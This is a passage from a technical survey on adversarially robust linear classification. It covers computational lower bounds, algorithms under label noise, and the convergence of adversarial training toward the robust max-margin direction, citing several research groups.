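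A run can fail if it adds a sample that even the best classifier gets wrong. But if the current weights make more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best classifier, then the best classifier gets at least one in eleven of the collected samples right. There is therefore a small but positive probability that all M guesses are such samples, and the algorithm repeats the run until one succeeds. For Euclidean attacks, M is of order 1/r², so the number of runs is exponential in 1/r². For sup-norm attacks, M has an extra factor of log d, so the number of runs is d raised to a power of order 1/r².

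For sup-norm attacks, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the exponent is essentially unavoidable for any method that outputs a linear classifier. The proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that even approximately solving 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. For Euclidean attacks, their earlier *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) gives a nearly matching lower bound. Sup-norm attacks are therefore harder for the learner as well as more damaging to a given classifier. The sup-norm lower bound covers only methods that output a linear classifier, and only when the permitted reduction in budget is small. It doesn't rule out a faster method that outputs something else or is robust at only 0.1r.

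### What milder noise allows

Montasser and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a linear classifier with no adversarial errors whenever one exists. The algorithm needs only an efficient way to check whether a point is a permitted perturbation and, if it isn't, to separate it from those that are. It therefore also covers attacks that can't be described by a norm, such as small rotations of an image.

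The result for norm-bounded attacks extends to labels that flip at random. If each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, and no input is within r of the true boundary, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a classifier with an adversarial error rate of at most η + ε for a perturbation budget slightly smaller than r.

They minimise a convex loss made of two straight lines that meet at a margin of r. The loss falls steeply below r and gently above it, with slopes in the ratio 1 − λ to λ, where λ is just above η. When the true classifier and w both place an input well beyond the margin, moving it further out lowers the loss a little if its label is right and raises it a lot if its label is wrong. With these slopes the two effects almost cancel on average, so flipped labels far from the boundary hardly influence w. The theorem of Bao and colleagues does not rule this out, because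 no input here has a label probability near one half.

Zou and colleagues allow arbitrary wrong labels but restrict the features. Their main assumption is that the features are spread out in every direction, like an isotropic Gaussian, with neither dense clusters nor gaps near the centre. Some inputs are then always close to the boundary, so OPT is at least of order r. For Euclidean attacks, they prove that ordinary adversarial training with a convex loss reaches an error rate of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. With a particular nonconvex loss, it reaches order OPT. If OPT is 1%, these orders are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants. The nonconvex loss never exceeds 2, so a mislabelled input cannot have the outsized influence it has on the logistic loss.

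The results are weaker for sup-norm attacks, where the nonconvex loss guarantees only d^(1/4)·OPT in the worst case. That guarantee also requires r to be at most of order d^(−3/4) and the clean error rate of the best robust classifier to be at most of order r/d. With 100 features, these limits are about 0.03 and 0.0003, again ignoring constants, so the theorem covers only weak attacks on nearly separable data.

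A convex loss is enough if the best classifier keeps every input, including those it misclassifies, at least a distance γ from the boundary. For perturbation budgets below γ by a fixed proportion, Zou and colleagues bound the adversarial error rate by a multiple of OPT/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

### The direction that gradient descent approaches

If some linear classifier withstands every permitted attack on the training sample, the adversarial logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up its weights raises every reduced margin and pushes the loss closer to zero. Gradient descent therefore makes w grow without limit, and only its direction can converge.

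Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identified that direction. It is the robust max-margin direction, the w of Euclidean length 1 that maximises

(smallest y·wᵀx in the training sample) − r‖w‖∗.

Without an attack, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the ordinary max-margin direction, which is the r = 0 case. Under a Euclidean attack, the subtracted term is r for every w of length 1, so adversarial training approaches the same direction as ordinary training. Under a sup-norm attack, the term is smaller for directions with fewer nonzero weights or more unequal ones, so adversarial training favors them.

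To withstand the largest possible sup-norm budget, a linear classifier must maximise its smallest margin relative to the ℓ1 norm of w. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm instead, so its limit withstands the training budget but not necessarily the largest possible one.

Li and colleagues needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) remove this restriction for sup-norm attacks. They prove that gradient descent on the full training sample approaches the robust max-margin direction with any constant step size. After t steps the distance to that direction is at most of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier result.

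They use two positive samples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with r = 1/4 to show that this rate is the best possible. The ordinary max-margin direction is about (0.89, 0.45), while the robust one is (1, 0) because the attacker can completely cancel the first sample's second feature. For large t, the distance to (1, 0) behaves like (ln ln t)/(ln t), which is still 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Practical training may therefore never get close to the limiting classifier.

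For any fixed training sample, the adversarial loss after t steps falls roughly as 1/t. But Feng and Paudice also prove that no rate holds for all samples. For every r below 2 and every sufficiently large T, they construct a sample on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size. The loss on this sample also increases infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size can speed up its decline to about 1/T².

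The construction is a single input with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny features. The tiny features are smaller than r, so their weights should be zero. But the slope of r|wⱼ| has magnitude r at any nonzero weight, however small, so each step overshoots zero. The tiny weights keep changing sign, and together they make B large. With T = 100 the construction needs 1.6 billion features, so although it rules out a universal guarantee, it doesn't show that ordinary data behave this way.

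Feng and Paudice experiment on neural networks, so their results don't test the theorems on linear classifiers. They train four kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 image data set with squared loss and track the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rises and then hovers around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rises and then oscillates with a downward trend. Replacing the attacks with small random perturbations produces the ordinary pattern, which suggests that the attacks cause the difference.

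Even if training could reach the robust max-margin direction, stopping earlier may be better. Donhauser and colleagues train linear classifiers on 1,000 samples with 8,000 features, using sup-norm attacks with r = 0.1. The true label is the sign of a single feature, without noise. As training continues, the smallest reduced margin in the sample keeps growing relative to the length of w, but the clean and adversarial error rates on new inputs both end up higher than they were earlier. A ridge penalty also avoids some of this increase.

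Donhauser and colleagues repeat the experiment with perturbations that never change the true label, and the adversarial error rate is again higher at the robust max-margin direction than with a well-chosen ridge penalty. The repeat tests one possible explanation for the original result, that the training attacks act as label noise. At the original budget, an attacker can push about 8% of inputs across the true boundary while their labels stay fixed.
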